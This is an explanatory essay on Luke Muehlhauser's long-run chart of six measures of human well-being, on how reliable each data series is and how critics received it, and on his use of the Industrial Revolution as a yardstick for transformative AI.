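# How Big a Deal Was the Industrial Revolution? Luke Muehlhauser's Long-Run Chart as a Yardstick for Transformative AI

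## What Muehlhauser asked, how he proceeded and what he found

The Industrial Revolution was the move from handwork to machines and factories that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century and reached much of the world over the next two hundred years. Economic historians tend to rank it above every other event since the beginning of farming. In 2017 the researcher Luke Muehlhauser tried to measure its impact in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He gathered six long-run measures of how well people lived and how much they could do, plotted them on one chart from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, and compared the years before industrialisation with the years after. All six lines are nearly flat for about 2,800 years and then turn sharply upward soon after 1800. Muehlhauser concluded that no other change in recorded history was nearly as large. Two years later his employer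 used the chart to show what it meant by "transformative AI", AI whose effects would be at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### Where the report came from

That employer is a grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser joined it in 2015, according to his staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser*. Before that he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI. As a research analyst at the grantmaker, he studied subjects as different as animal consciousness and forecasting. He now directs its grants on AI governance and international policy. His current title dates from July 2026, when Caleb Watney took over American AI policy and Muehlhauser renamed his own team, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy,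 Caleb Watney* (2026).

The report started from a funder's question. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible with a limited budget can ask which developments might have an enormous effect on civilisation, and whether a grant could push any of them in a better direction. Muehlhauser's example is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming in poor countries during the twentieth century. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for some of the early work. Some people credit the result with turning India from a country in famine into a wheat exporter, and with saving more than a billion people from starvation. The foundation could not have known this in advance. But one success of that size makes up for a great many failed grants, an approach that Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's managing director, called hits-based giving. (Muehlhauser did not examine the evidence for the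 Green Revolution's effects, and noted that they are hard to trace to any one funder.)

A funder who thinks this way needs some idea of how large the largest hits can be. Muehlhauser suspected that some future developments might have a larger impact than the Green Revolution, closer to that of the Industrial Revolution. He followed Karnofsky in calling changes that large "transformative", though he conceded that most people use the word for far smaller things. Before looking for future transformative developments, he wanted to measure the one that everybody agrees on. He asked how much human well-being differed before and after the Industrial Revolution, and whether any other transition in recorded history was comparable. He also asked how bad a catastrophe would have to be to undo the gains, and what the answers implied about the future.

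Muehlhauser's report grew out of an investigation for Open Philanthropy, but he became fascinated and spent a good deal of his own time elaborating it. Vetting and editing it for the organisation's website would have taken more work than it was worth, so he put it on his personal site. In a note at the top, he says that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's position on anything and contains only his "own personal guesses and opinions". He called his conclusions initial and tentative. In the companion blog post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, published on 12 September 2017, Muehlhauser (2017) wrote that it would not take much further study and debate to make him revise the speculations heavily or drop them. The report does have nearly eighty footnotes and a public spreadsheet, so readers can usually trace a number to its source.

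### Four steps

Muehlhauser listed the key aspects of human well-being, looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE, charted the measures up to 2000 CE, and then checked how much they differed between the two eras.

For the first step, he listed what seemed fundamental to him, without aiming for philosophical precision, and expected others to dispute the list. Three of its seven entries concern what he called empowerment, the ability to live the kind of life one wants. He illustrated these three with the example of building a house. Power tools make the job easier, but the builder must be able to draw large amounts of energy from a grid (energy capture), somebody must already have invented the tools (technological empowerment), and neighbours or rulers must not stop the builder (political freedom).

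| Aspect of well-being | Long-run measure |
|---|---|
| Subjective well-being (happiness, satisfaction, a sense of meaning) | None found |
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth |
| Economic well-being | GDP per capita; share of people in extreme poverty |
| Energy capture | Kilocalories per person per day, counting food, fuel and raw materials |
| Technological empowerment | War-making capacity, a score devised by the historian Ian Morris |
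| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy |
| Social well-being (trust, community, relationships) | None found |

The second step shaped the outcome most. Researchers began to measure happiness and social trust only recently, so Muehlhauser dropped these two of the seven aspects for lack of data and used six measures to cover the other five. On the chart and in what follows, "well-being" therefore means health, material wealth, power over the physical world and a share in government. He regarded subjective well-being as arguably the most important aspect, and he was not sure that it had risen as dramatically as the rest.

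In the third step, Muehlhauser gave each measure its own vertical axis and did not combine them into a weighted index. Years of life and kilocalories have no common unit, so a reader can compare the shapes of the lines and the dates at which they bend, but not their heights. In the fourth step, he compared the lines by eye, without a statistical test for a break in the series. This is less of a weakness when the differences are this large, but it leaves the date of the bend somewhat imprecise.

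### Some terms

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years that newborns would live if death rates at every age stayed as they were when they were born. In the pre-industrial world, it was much lower than the age at which a typical adult died, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that half of all children died at the age of two and everyone else lived to 58. Life expectancy at birth would be 30, although nobody died anywhere near that age. Muehlhauser chose the measure because it combines in one number the harm from hunger, infection, violence and accidents, and the effect of whatever people did to prevent them. Falling child mortality accounts for a good part of the modern rise in life expectancy, but not all of it.

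GDP per capita is a year's output of goods and services divided by the number of people, adjusted for price differences across times and places. It roughly measures what people can buy, and it also correlates with things that money does not obviously buy. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), the economist Basil Halperin plotted it country by country and found that people in richer countries are on average more satisfied with their lives, live longer and lose fewer babies. These comparisons between countries do not show whether the same relation held across three thousand years. An average also does not show who gets the output, so it helps that Muehlhauser paired GDP per capita with the share of people in extreme poverty. He pointed out that an extra $500 does more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone with $50,000 a year.

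In a Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus, who described how it works in 1798, a gain in output ends in more people rather than higher income per person. The journalist Matthew Yglesias explains the mechanism in *Human history in the very long run* (2021), an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring. When new farmland opens up, the first settlers have room for orchards and pasture, so they eat well and more of their children survive. The next generations must feed more people from the same land, so they replace the orchards and pasture with grain, which yields far more calories per acre but takes far more labour. The land ends up supporting many more people, who work harder and eat worse than the first settlers did.

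The mechanism also works in reverse. The historian Willem Jongman, whom Muehlhauser quoted in a footnote, called the Black Death "a blessing in disguise for the survivors" because it left each worker with more land. Jongman thought that incomes before industrialisation ranged from near subsistence to about three times subsistence, and that a few places, including Rome in the late Republic and early Empire, had real growth for a time.

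Income per person could therefore stay flat for the 2,800 years on the left-hand side of the chart despite a great deal of invention. According to Yglesias, ironworking and windmills were real advances, but they came slowly enough for population growth to catch up, and landlords, rulers and soldiers took much of the surplus. In a footnote added to the companion post four days after publication, Muehlhauser said he did not mean to deny important progress before the Industrial Revolution.

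### Dating the bend

Historians usually place the Industrial Revolution in Britain between about 1760 and 1830. The global curves bend toward the end of that period or shortly after it, and Muehlhauser put the range at roughly 1800 to 1880. He therefore called the years from 1000 BCE to 1760 the pre-industrial era and the years after 1800 the post-industrial era, leaving the four decades between them in neither. He called the bend a "trajectory change", meaning a lasting turn in the long-run curve rather than a dip or spike from which the curve recovers.

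Muehlhauser offered two partial explanations for the lag. Industry took a long time to spread beyond Britain and Western Europe, and within each region, Britain included, ordinary people usually weren't better off until several decades after it arrived. The economic historian Robert Allen, whom Yglesias cited, holds that British working-class wages did not start to rise until around 1840, two generations after British factories started running.

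These dates are all approximate. The companion post puts the bend at 1800 to 1870, though in its first version the range began in 1820. According to Slow Boring, there was no real sign of sustained progress on a global scale until the second half of the twentieth century. The later date can be consistent with the earlier ones, because a world average starts to climb as soon as a few countries pull away from the rest, and it can keep climbing for a century while most people see little of the gain.

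### The finding

Muehlhauser's main finding is that the gains since the Industrial Revolution are vastly larger than any earlier fluctuation, and that nothing else in recorded history, for better or worse, comes close in size. Life expectancy shows this most clearly. Historians' estimates suggest that the global average stayed between about 25 and 30 years throughout the pre-industrial era, probably rising slowly, so it may have varied by as much as 5 years. Its post-industrial peak, up to the year 2000, was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak, more than seven times the earlier variation. The 5-year figure is less certain than the 36-year one because it comes from the width of a range that historians think likely, rather than from a recorded series. But even if the pre-industrial variation had been twice as large, the later gain would still be more than three times its size.

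The six measures also moved together, all bending sharply at about the same time. Muehlhauser thought this notable, because health, wealth and political freedom could easily have risen and fallen in different centuries. He was concerned with the size of the change, and for convenience he assumed that the Industrial Revolution was its main cause, though he called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove.

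In the companion post, Muehlhauser summarized recorded history in one sentence: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." His school history books had given him a different impression, because they dwelt on the wheel, writing, money, cavalry, the fall of Rome and the Protestant Reformation. He wrote that each of those chapters could have ended by saying that global well-being still stayed roughly where it had been for millennia, by every measure available.

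That was the first of his three speculations, and the one he held most firmly. The second was that, with complete data, productivity and, to a lesser extent, political freedom would explain most of the variation in human well-being over recorded history. He included political freedom mostly because of slavery, whose history he suspected would not follow the other curves until about 1900. The third concerned how many deaths it would take to divert civilisation from its present course.

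### How the chart spread

One blogger responded within the month in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), agreeing that Muehlhauser was irrefutably right about a lot as far as the magnitude of the change in living conditions was concerned. The chart reached a much larger audience in 2018, when the news site Vox published an article about it titled *Human history, in one chart*. Vox claimed in the subheading that almost all the gains in human well-being had happened since the Industrial Revolution. This claim goes further than the report, which has no data on happiness or social life. Muehlhauser made much the same point to Vox's reporter, stressing how many metrics were missing. He added that a chart alone cannot demonstrate causation, and that one would have to compare, region by region, when industry arrived and when well-being began to improve.

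Vox concluded that somebody who looked at the same figures in 1800 might have thought nothing could ever really change the human condition, and would have been wrong within a lifetime or two. Three years later, Yglesias argued that the steady progress people now take for granted rests on a short and unusual stretch of history, so people should take seriously both a long collapse and a far stranger technological future.

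Others were more critical. The writer Pat Kane, in *When you see human history, in a single graph* (2018), called it a great little study but thought the upward spikes contradicted one another: poverty fell and democracy spread, but growth in energy use and output came to threaten the climate, and war-making capacity shot up alongside life expectancy. CarwilBJ, in a harsher thread (*CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*), asked why Vox had not consulted a single historian or anthropologist. CarwilBJ objected that war-making capacity and energy capture are "the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself", so a chart built on them was bound to make industrialisation look like the great event. That is a fair complaint about two of the six lines, but it does not apply to life expectancy, which could have stayed flat or fallen as factories spread. CarwilBJ's other main objection was that several of the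 series simply project the world of about 1800 back to the beginning of time, with democracy fixed at zero despite Iroquois self-government.

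## How the six data series were built and how far each can be trusted

Nobody recorded a world average for any of the six measures in 1000 BCE, or even in 1700. For the centuries before 1800, Muehlhauser drew the lines for life expectancy and extreme poverty himself, following what historians broadly believe, and set democracy to zero. The GDP per capita figures come from an economist who estimated past incomes from population growth. The figures for energy capture and war-making capacity come from a historian who estimated them only for the most developed regions. The flat left side of the chart is therefore mostly inference, and some of the inferences are much more reliable than others.

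### Life expectancy

Muehlhauser based his pre-industrial life expectancy range of 25 to 30 years partly on the work of Max Roser, the economist behind the statistics website Our World in Data, who puts the pre-modern figure at around 30 in every region. He also collected local estimates. Skeletons from northern Egypt suggest 21 years for the period from 6000 to 3000 BCE. Records of Qing lineages in China suggest 26 years for 1644 to 1739 and 32 for the century after that. An estimate of 20 to 35 years for Europe is based on the birth and death rates that would have kept the population roughly stable, rather than on skeletons. One figure for late imperial China reaches the lower forties, and Muehlhauser found no regional estimate above 45.

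The life expectancy line is the most reliable of the six because different kinds of evidence lead to similar numbers. Even if the world average had been 40, the gain by 2000 would still be about 26 years. However, Muehlhauser drew the line smooth even though he expected true data to show sharp dips for disasters such as the Black Death, so it is a poor guide to how much life expectancy fluctuated before 1800.

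### GDP per capita

The income figures come from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), by the Berkeley economist J. Bradford De Long. He started from Angus Maddison's estimates of world income since 1820 and a much longer series of world population. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person and population growth moved closely together, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person (in 1990 dollars). De Long assumed the same link held before 1820, when population grew very slowly, so his formula gives very low incomes for that period.

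The reasoning is Malthusian. If any surplus goes into raising more children, the rate of population growth reveals its size. That is sensible, but it means the GDP line cannot independently confirm that the pre-industrial world was poor and stagnant. De Long acknowledged this when he reprinted the paper in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), writing that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air". He then offered a check that does not depend on population. Skeletons show that adult men in the pre-industrial farming world averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. This is evidence of low and stagnant living standards, but it does not support any particular dollar figure.

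The smaller bumps in the income line deserve less trust. Muehlhauser observed that income fluctuated a fair bit between the years 1 and 1800, but those fluctuations are just changes in estimated population growth, converted into dollars. The population estimates are also weak. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* compares the main data sets and finds that many of them reuse one another's figures. De Long's population series draws mainly on a 1978 atlas whose authors joked that on rare occasions they had "pulled figures out of the sky".

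De Long also adjusted for new goods. Maddison valued past output at recent prices, which takes no account of goods that nobody in 1800 could buy at any price. De Long reckoned that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth since then by four, "somewhat arbitrarily" by his own account, and published a second series without this adjustment. Muehlhauser's numbers match the adjusted series.

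| Year | Income per person, with the new-goods adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 127 | 471 |
| 1 CE | 109 | 404 |
| 1300 | 89 | 331 |
| 1800 | 195 | 722 |
| 1850 | 300 | 788 |
| 1900 | 679 | 1,263 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 |

Income rose about 34-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and about 8-fold without it. The adjustment also makes the bend sharper, since the adjusted series rises by 54 percent between 1800 and 1850 and the unadjusted one by only 9 percent. Muehlhauser did not discuss the choice where he presented the figures.

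De Long defended the adjustment by writing that he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on the kinds of goods that existed before 1800. Newberry answered that the fair comparison is with someone who grew up around 1800 and would not miss newer goods, and preferred the unadjusted series because the factor of four is admittedly arbitrary. Newberry also looked at the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work and draws on far more research. Its regional estimates start only in the year 1, and in the 2020 release they do not add up cleanly to a world total. From both sources, Newberry still concluded that income per person went through a single transition, around 1800. An eightfold rise is also large compared with earlier changes, since the lowest and highest unadjusted figures between 1000 BCE and 1800 differ by a factor of only 2.2.

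### Extreme poverty

The poverty data begin in 1820. Roser combined World Bank figures with earlier estimates by two economists, and counted people as extremely poor if they lived on less than $1 a day, adjusted for the cost of living. For the years before 1820, Muehlhauser drew a gradually rising line for the share of people *not* in extreme poverty, because he thought nearly everyone outside a small elite was extremely poor.

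Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, dispute that view. They define extreme poverty as being unable to get essential goods, and argue that national accounts and price-adjusted exchange rates do not adequately capture this. They looked instead at height, mortality, and wages relative to the cost of basic needs in five world regions since the sixteenth century. Hickel and Sullivan (2023), in *Capitalism, Global Poverty, and the Case for Democratic Socialism*, concluded from these data that 90 percent of the world, or even 75 percent, is unlikely to have lived in extreme poverty before the rise of capitalism. They think the usual graph makes the poverty of 1820 look like humanity's original condition. Sullivan and Hickel also date significant progress later than Muehlhauser does, to the 1880s in north-western Europe and the middle of the twentieth century in poorer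 regions.

The dispute predates the 2023 paper. Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell had defended the long-run graph in 2019. In Resilience's *A Response to Max Roser* (2019), Hickel complained that they had ignored most of his arguments, including his claim that the World Bank's later line of $1.90 a day is too low to mean much. In another reply on Resilience, Hickel quoted a more direct answer about the historical data, that economic historians do try to account for what people produced outside the market, but he did not accept it.

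If Sullivan and Hickel are right, Muehlhauser's line shows too many poor people before 1820 and improves too early. Their criticism also means that the chart's two economic lines partly repeat each other, because poverty estimates based on national accounts are not independent of GDP.

### Democracy

Muehlhauser measured political freedom as the share of people living under governments that score as democracies in Polity IV, a dataset of ratings that starts in 1800. The share that year was 0.69 percent. He had no data for earlier years and set them all to zero. He called this "somewhat inaccurate" but was confident that ratings for earlier regimes, had they existed, would have left the trend much the same. That is plausible for states, but Polity IV covers regimes, so it doesn't count people who governed themselves without a state, however free they were. Muehlhauser also suspected that the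 share of people with the right to vote would rise later and more gradually than the line he used.

### Energy capture and war-making capacity

Both series come from the Stanford historian Ian Morris, who wanted to explain why the West came to dominate the world. In *Social Development* (2010), he scored societies on their ability to get things done. He later expanded that work into *The Measure of Civilization*, the book Muehlhauser used. Morris followed only the most developed "core" of the West and of the East, and these cores moved over time. The Western core was around the eastern Mediterranean for most of history, in Britain and France by 1800, and in the United States by 2000.

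Morris started his energy-capture estimates from a 1971 magazine diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, which had six data points and cited no sources. He adjusted these figures using evidence about crops, housing, wages, shipwrecks and lead pollution. Reliable statistics go back only to the early nineteenth century in the West, and even those leave out much of the plant material that peasants burned and built with. Morris admitted that combining such evidence "calls for constant guesswork", but he thought no expert would question the rough limits.

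His Western figures, in kilocalories per person per day, rise from 20,000 in 1000 BCE to 31,000 under the early Roman Empire, fall to 25,000 by 700 CE and reach 38,000 in 1800. They then rise to 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000, though the figure for 2000 is for Americans rather than the whole world. In the Eastern core, which by 2000 included Japan, the figure rose from 36,000 in 1800 to 104,000 in 2000, about threefold, compared with sixfold in the West. Muehlhauser guessed that a world series would bend less sharply.

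Morris called it "mistaken" to claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person in 100,000 BCE, because people had slowly gained better houses, more fuel and more goods even when their food did not improve. He estimated that Western energy capture nearly doubled between 1000 BCE and 1800.

War-making capacity has no natural unit. Morris divided an index of 1,000 points equally among four traits, so the leading society in 2000 gets 250 points for each, and he worked backward from there by judging ratios. A standard British rifle of 1900 normally fired 20 to 30 rounds a minute, and an American M16 fires 700 to 950. Guns, ships, aircraft and guided weapons had changed at least as much. Morris chose an overall ratio of 50 to 1 between 2000 and 1900, which gives the West 5 points in 1900. He judged that capacity grew tenfold in the nineteenth century, which gives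 0.5 points in 1800. No system before 1600 reaches 0.2 points.

Morris called the first of these ratios "no more than a guesstimate" and thought 100 to 1 just as plausible. The exact scores therefore mean little, but no reasonable correction would make the pre-industrial scores visible on an axis that runs to 250. The same arithmetic puts about 98 percent of the Western rise in points after 1900, so this line turns visibly upward much later than Muehlhauser's "shortly after 1800".

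Reviewers liked the openness of Morris's work more than some of its methods. *Developing Scales of Development* (Currie 2014) pointed out that Morris did not calculate the war-making scores directly from quantitative estimates. Morris also sometimes scored one region by comparing it with the other, which builds part of the result of his East–West comparison into the data. Currie added that energy capture usually supplies 75 percent or more of the index. These last two problems matter less for Muehlhauser, who compared periods rather than regions and did not add the scores together. Christopher Chase-Dunn, reviewing the book for IROWS, a research institute on world-systems at the University of California, Riverside, found it very useful but "rather core-centric". That is a bigger problem for Muehlhauser's chart, because he plotted figures for the leading regions next to averages for the whole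 world.

### Bjork-James's objections

The critic who posted as CarwilBJ in 2018 is Carwil Bjork-James, a cultural anthropologist, according to his Vanderbilt University faculty page, *Carwil Bjork-James*. He drew on the history of anthropology when he complained that energy capture and war-making capacity are industrial society's measures of itself. Some anthropologists in the mid-twentieth century briefly treated energy per person as a measure of progress. Later researchers found that farming gave people more energy but made their lives shorter and less free, with less leisure. Bjork-James wrote that even Leslie White, a founder of the energy school, came to accept this view.

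The skeletons that De Long cited also suggest that energy capture and well-being can diverge for a very long time. People before farming were about as tall as people are today, and farmers were about six inches shorter, even though Morris's figures for energy capture rise over the same millennia. Morris warned that a higher score does not mean that people are luckier or happier.

Muehlhauser had conceded that war-making capacity might seem an odd measure of well-being. He used it as a proxy for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can fly people and goods just as fast, and one that can mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of technology, but it does not show that technology made people better off. Muehlhauser needs the line for life expectancy to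 show that.

Bjork-James made one factual mistake when he wrote that the chart measures war in "some kind of energy unit" rather than in deaths. The unit is Morris's points. Morris scored energy capture on the same 250-point scale and discussed bombs in tons of TNT, which may explain the confusion. Bjork-James was right that the score does not include deaths, which Muehlhauser estimated separately.

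Bjork-James also argued that inflation-adjusted dollars do not work for comparisons across centuries, and that people should distrust any measure that puts the vast majority of past humans in extreme poverty. This is close to Sullivan and Hickel's argument. Muehlhauser made clear that the poverty line before 1820 is an assumption, and he suspected that a different threshold would leave the overall story the same. These caveats do not fully address the objection, because a different threshold would still be in dollars.

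### How the finding holds up under harsher assumptions

One way to test the chart is to replace Muehlhauser's choices with less favourable ones.

| Measure | Basis before 1800 | Change as charted | Change on a harsher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | Drawn line, backed by local estimates | Up 36 years | Up 26 years, if the earlier average was 40 |
| GDP per capita | Formula applied to population growth | 34-fold since 1800 | 8-fold, without the new-goods adjustment |
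| Extreme poverty | Drawn line | Down from nearly everyone | Down from less than 75 percent |
| Energy capture | Estimates for core regions | 6-fold since 1800 (West) | 3-fold (East) |
| War-making capacity | Judged scores for core regions | 500-fold since 1800 (West) | 100-fold (East) |
| Democracy | Set to zero | Up from 0.69 percent | Unknown, if stateless peoples count |

The modern gains in health, income, energy and military power are still larger than the earlier changes, so Muehlhauser's claim about size holds for the things he measured. But the margin is sometimes much smaller than it looks on the chart. Energy capture in the East rose threefold, which is not overwhelmingly more than the near-doubling in the West over the previous 2,800 years, though the Eastern rise took only two centuries.

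His observation that all six measures bent together is weaker. Poverty overlaps with GDP, and Morris described war-making capacity as a function of energy capture, so the six are not all independent. It is also doubtful that they bent at the same time. Unadjusted income barely moves before 1850, most of the rise in the war-making score comes after 1900, and Sullivan and Hickel date the main gains in welfare later still for much of the world.

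### What the chart leaves out

Muehlhauser found mixed evidence on happiness. People who live today in conditions like those before industrialization report much lower well-being than most. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs. Researchers also have not properly tested whether survey answers mean the same thing across cultures and centuries.

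Holden Karnofsky's later *Has life gotten better?* covers a wider range of questions over a shorter period. Karnofsky went through all the charts on Our World in Data and concluded that human life had improved over the last few hundred years. Poverty, hunger, physical health and education had improved consistently. Mental health looked mostly flat on limited data, and deaths from substance use had risen since 1990. He found no good data series for job satisfaction or a sense of meaning. He guessed that these had improved too, because people can now choose more freely among jobs, partners and ways of life, but he expected others to disagree. Most of his data start in 1800 or later, so they cannot show whether these aspects of life were flat before then.

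Of the chart's omissions, slavery bears most directly on its shape. Muehlhauser thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, and he tried to estimate it but did not get close to finishing. He planned to collect every scholarly estimate for a given place and time, fill the gaps with guesses based on the most similar societies, and show the resulting curve to experts.

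Muehlhauser's expectations changed several times. A chart of the dates on which states abolished slavery seemed to match the other curves, with a rapid rise after about 1775. Then he read that serfdom had almost entirely replaced slavery in France by around 1200, which suggested a much earlier turning point. Further reading pointed back toward the nineteenth century. Slavery had flourished in the Islamic world during the Middle Ages, and in Africa it reached its greatest extent in the 1850s and 1860s, when slaves made up between a fifth and a half of the population in many areas. Many serfs were also arguably hardly freer than slaves. Muehlhauser left the question open, so the measure of freedom he would have preferred may not fit the pattern of the other six.

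He also left out animals for simplicity, though he hoped to study them later. Karnofsky thought their average quality of life had probably followed a very different path from that of humans, and called the rise of factory farming "a massive negative development". A measure of well-being that included farmed animals could show a much smaller gain since 1800, or even a loss, depending on how much weight it gave them.

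## Whether any other event compares, and how sudden the change was

One way to check Muehlhauser's claim that nothing else in recorded history matched the gains since 1800 is to see whether the worst disasters lowered the curves. Another is to ask how much of the contrast with earlier centuries comes from how he drew the chart, because a line that looks flat for 2,800 years on one scale can climb steadily on another.

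### The deadliest catastrophes

Muehlhauser looked for events that killed the largest share of the world's population within three decades or less. He had hoped to take the numbers from Wikipedia, which gave up to 200 million deaths for the Black Death. He traced that figure through the academic literature, and every chain of citations he could follow ended at a 1988 magazine article about fleas, which had added together three separate pandemics. So he started from a book by Matthew White for wars and massacres, and made his own estimates for pandemics.

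| Catastrophe | Years | Share of world population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% |
| Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty, China | 1635–1662 | 4.6% |
| 1918 flu | 1918–1919 | 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% |

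For the Black Death, he worked out the lowest and highest death tolls he found plausible in each region.

| Region | Low estimate (millions) | High estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 25% of 75 = 18.75 | 60% of 80 = 48.00 |
| Egypt | 25% of 4.2 = 1.05 | 33% of 8 = 2.64 |
| Syria | 33% of 1.2 = 0.40 | 33% of 1.2 = 0.40 |
| Rest of Middle East and North Africa | 33% of 2 = 0.66 | 33% of 6 = 1.98 |
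| Rest of Asia | almost none | 15.00 |
| Total | 20.9 | 68.0 |

He then took the geometric mean of the two totals, √(20.9 × 68.0) ≈ 37.7 million, or 9.7 percent of the world population. An ordinary average would give 44.4 million. The 9.7 percent figure is less precise than it looks, because the two totals are roughly 5 and 17.5 percent of the same population, and the higher one includes 15 million deaths in Asia for which he had no direct evidence.

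As far as Muehlhauser could tell, none of these events had a lasting effect on human well-being, or even on the size of the world's population. For the earlier disasters, he relied on historians' view that populations usually recovered from such losses within a few decades. The smooth lines he drew on the chart are not evidence that those disasters had no lasting effect.

### The 15 percent threshold

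Muehlhauser also asked how deadly a catastrophe would have to be to cause a "reverse industrial revolution". He gave the medieval disasters little weight, because they struck a mostly Malthusian world, and a fast-rising modern economy may be easier to derail than a stagnant one. That left the First World War and the 1918 flu, which he counted as one catastrophe because they came close together and the war made the flu worse. Together they killed about 4.1 percent of the world's population, but the upward trends continued.

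He guessed that he should start to worry seriously at about four times that 4.1 percent loss. That comes to 16.4 percent, which he rounded to 15 to avoid fake precision. In 2017, 15 percent of the world's population was about 1.1 billion people.

Muehlhauser wrote that he chose this level "somewhat arbitrarily", and the historical record gives no basis for the factor of four. The double catastrophe is a single case of recovery from a loss of about 4 percent, which would fit a threshold of 8 percent or 30 percent equally well. He quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compared humanity to a sapling whose caretaker knows nothing about saplings and so could not be confident that it would recover from losing 40 percent of its branches. Muehlhauser also thought that a worldwide authoritarian regime could bend the curves downward without killing a billion people.

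COVID-19 came after Muehlhauser's report and was too small to help set the threshold. The World Health Organization's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) from 2020 to 2023. That is more than half of Muehlhauser's estimate for the Black Death, but only 0.3 percent of a world population of about eight billion, well below the 1 percent an event normally needed to get onto his list.

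### Changes that a disaster may have prevented

A flat line could also hide a disaster's effect, if living standards would have taken off without it. Muehlhauser called this an "invisible" trajectory change. He conceded that it was possible, but his reading of history made him doubt that it had ever happened, though not with strong confidence. Historians seem to agree that the Industrial Revolution needed several conditions at once, so a disaster could have prevented an earlier one only if all the other conditions were already in place. The ancient Mediterranean had no industrial revolution, even though Archimedes tested mathematical models of nature, Heron described a working steam engine, and somebody built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating the phases of the moon.

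This is a good argument against the idea that a disaster stopped an industrial revolution that was about to begin. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a disaster caused a long delay, since a disaster could have removed one condition centuries before the others were in place. The three-decade limit also excludes some of the most likely candidates from Muehlhauser's list. He named the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the European conquest of the Americas, in which deaths accumulated over centuries and estimates of the original population vary hugely.

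### Linear and logarithmic scales

By Muehlhauser's rounded figures, GDP per capita stayed between 90 and 200 dollars for the 2,800 years before 1800, then reached 6,539 dollars by 2000. The rise from 200 to 6,539 dollars is about 58 times as large as the gap between 90 and 200. Income varied 2.2-fold before 1800, which is little more than one doubling, and then rose 33-fold, or about five doublings, in 200 years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances, the later rise is therefore about 4.4 times as tall as the earlier range.

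The logarithmic comparison is better for income, because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Without De Long's adjustment for new goods, the later rise is only about 2.7 times as tall as the earlier range. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rejected the adjustment in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He pointed out that De Long applied it only after 1800, although goods had also become better and more varied in many places between 800 and 1800. The choice of scale matters less for life expectancy, since the sevenfold difference in years is still about fourfold on a logarithmic scale.

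The blogger Zach Freitas-Groff raised a more basic problem in *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* An exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, looks flat and then steep on a linear scale, and the date when it seems to take off depends on how far the axis runs. Freitas-Groff added that measurement errors are probably larger for earlier periods, so slow early growth could have gone undetected.

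A logarithmic chart answers the first point, because steady exponential growth appears on it as a straight line. The one a reader made for Muehlhauser within days of the companion post still bends sharply between about 1800 and 1870. Freitas-Groff also reported that commenters had calculated growth to be faster than exponential. The growth rate must therefore have risen. The point about undetected early growth is harder to answer, because the early income figures are estimated from population.

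### Progress that income does not show

Income per person is a poor guide to what a Malthusian society can do. De Long (2025), in *The False Calm Before Steam*, measured the world's technology with an index that counts both:

index = average income per person × √population

If income per person stays the same and population quadruples, the index doubles. De Long chose the square root of population as a compromise. Leaving population out would ignore that feeding more people from the same land takes better technology. Multiplying by the whole population would give total output, without accounting for the fact that each extra person can also work and think. He does not insist on this exact power. He set the index at 1 in 1870.

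| Period | Index at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE–150 CE | 0.147 | 0.060% |
| 150–800 | 0.29 | 0.007% |
| 800–1500 | 0.31 | 0.056% |
| 1500–1770 | 0.46 | 0.17% |
| 1770–1870 | 0.71 | 0.33% |
| 1870–2024 | 1.0 | 2.1% |

The index rises almost fivefold between 1000 BCE and 1770, but this growth is barely visible in Muehlhauser's income line. Most of it supported more people at about the same standard of living, so it does not refute his claim about well-being. But it is evidence against reading the chart as showing that little happened before 1800.

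De Long's index also supports Muehlhauser on the size of the change, since it reached 27.1 in 2024, but its main break comes later. Its growth rate roughly doubled around 1770 and then rose about sixfold around 1870. De Long calls all these figures guesses, and the older ones depend on the same kind of uncertain population estimates as his income series.

### The agricultural revolution

The spread of farming is the best candidate for a change of comparable size, but it falls outside the chart. It began around 10,000 BCE, long before recorded history, and Muehlhauser said little about it because the data on well-being are so limited. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* reviews the available evidence. Farming clearly allowed more people to live. By one dataset's estimates, the world's population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7000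 BCE.

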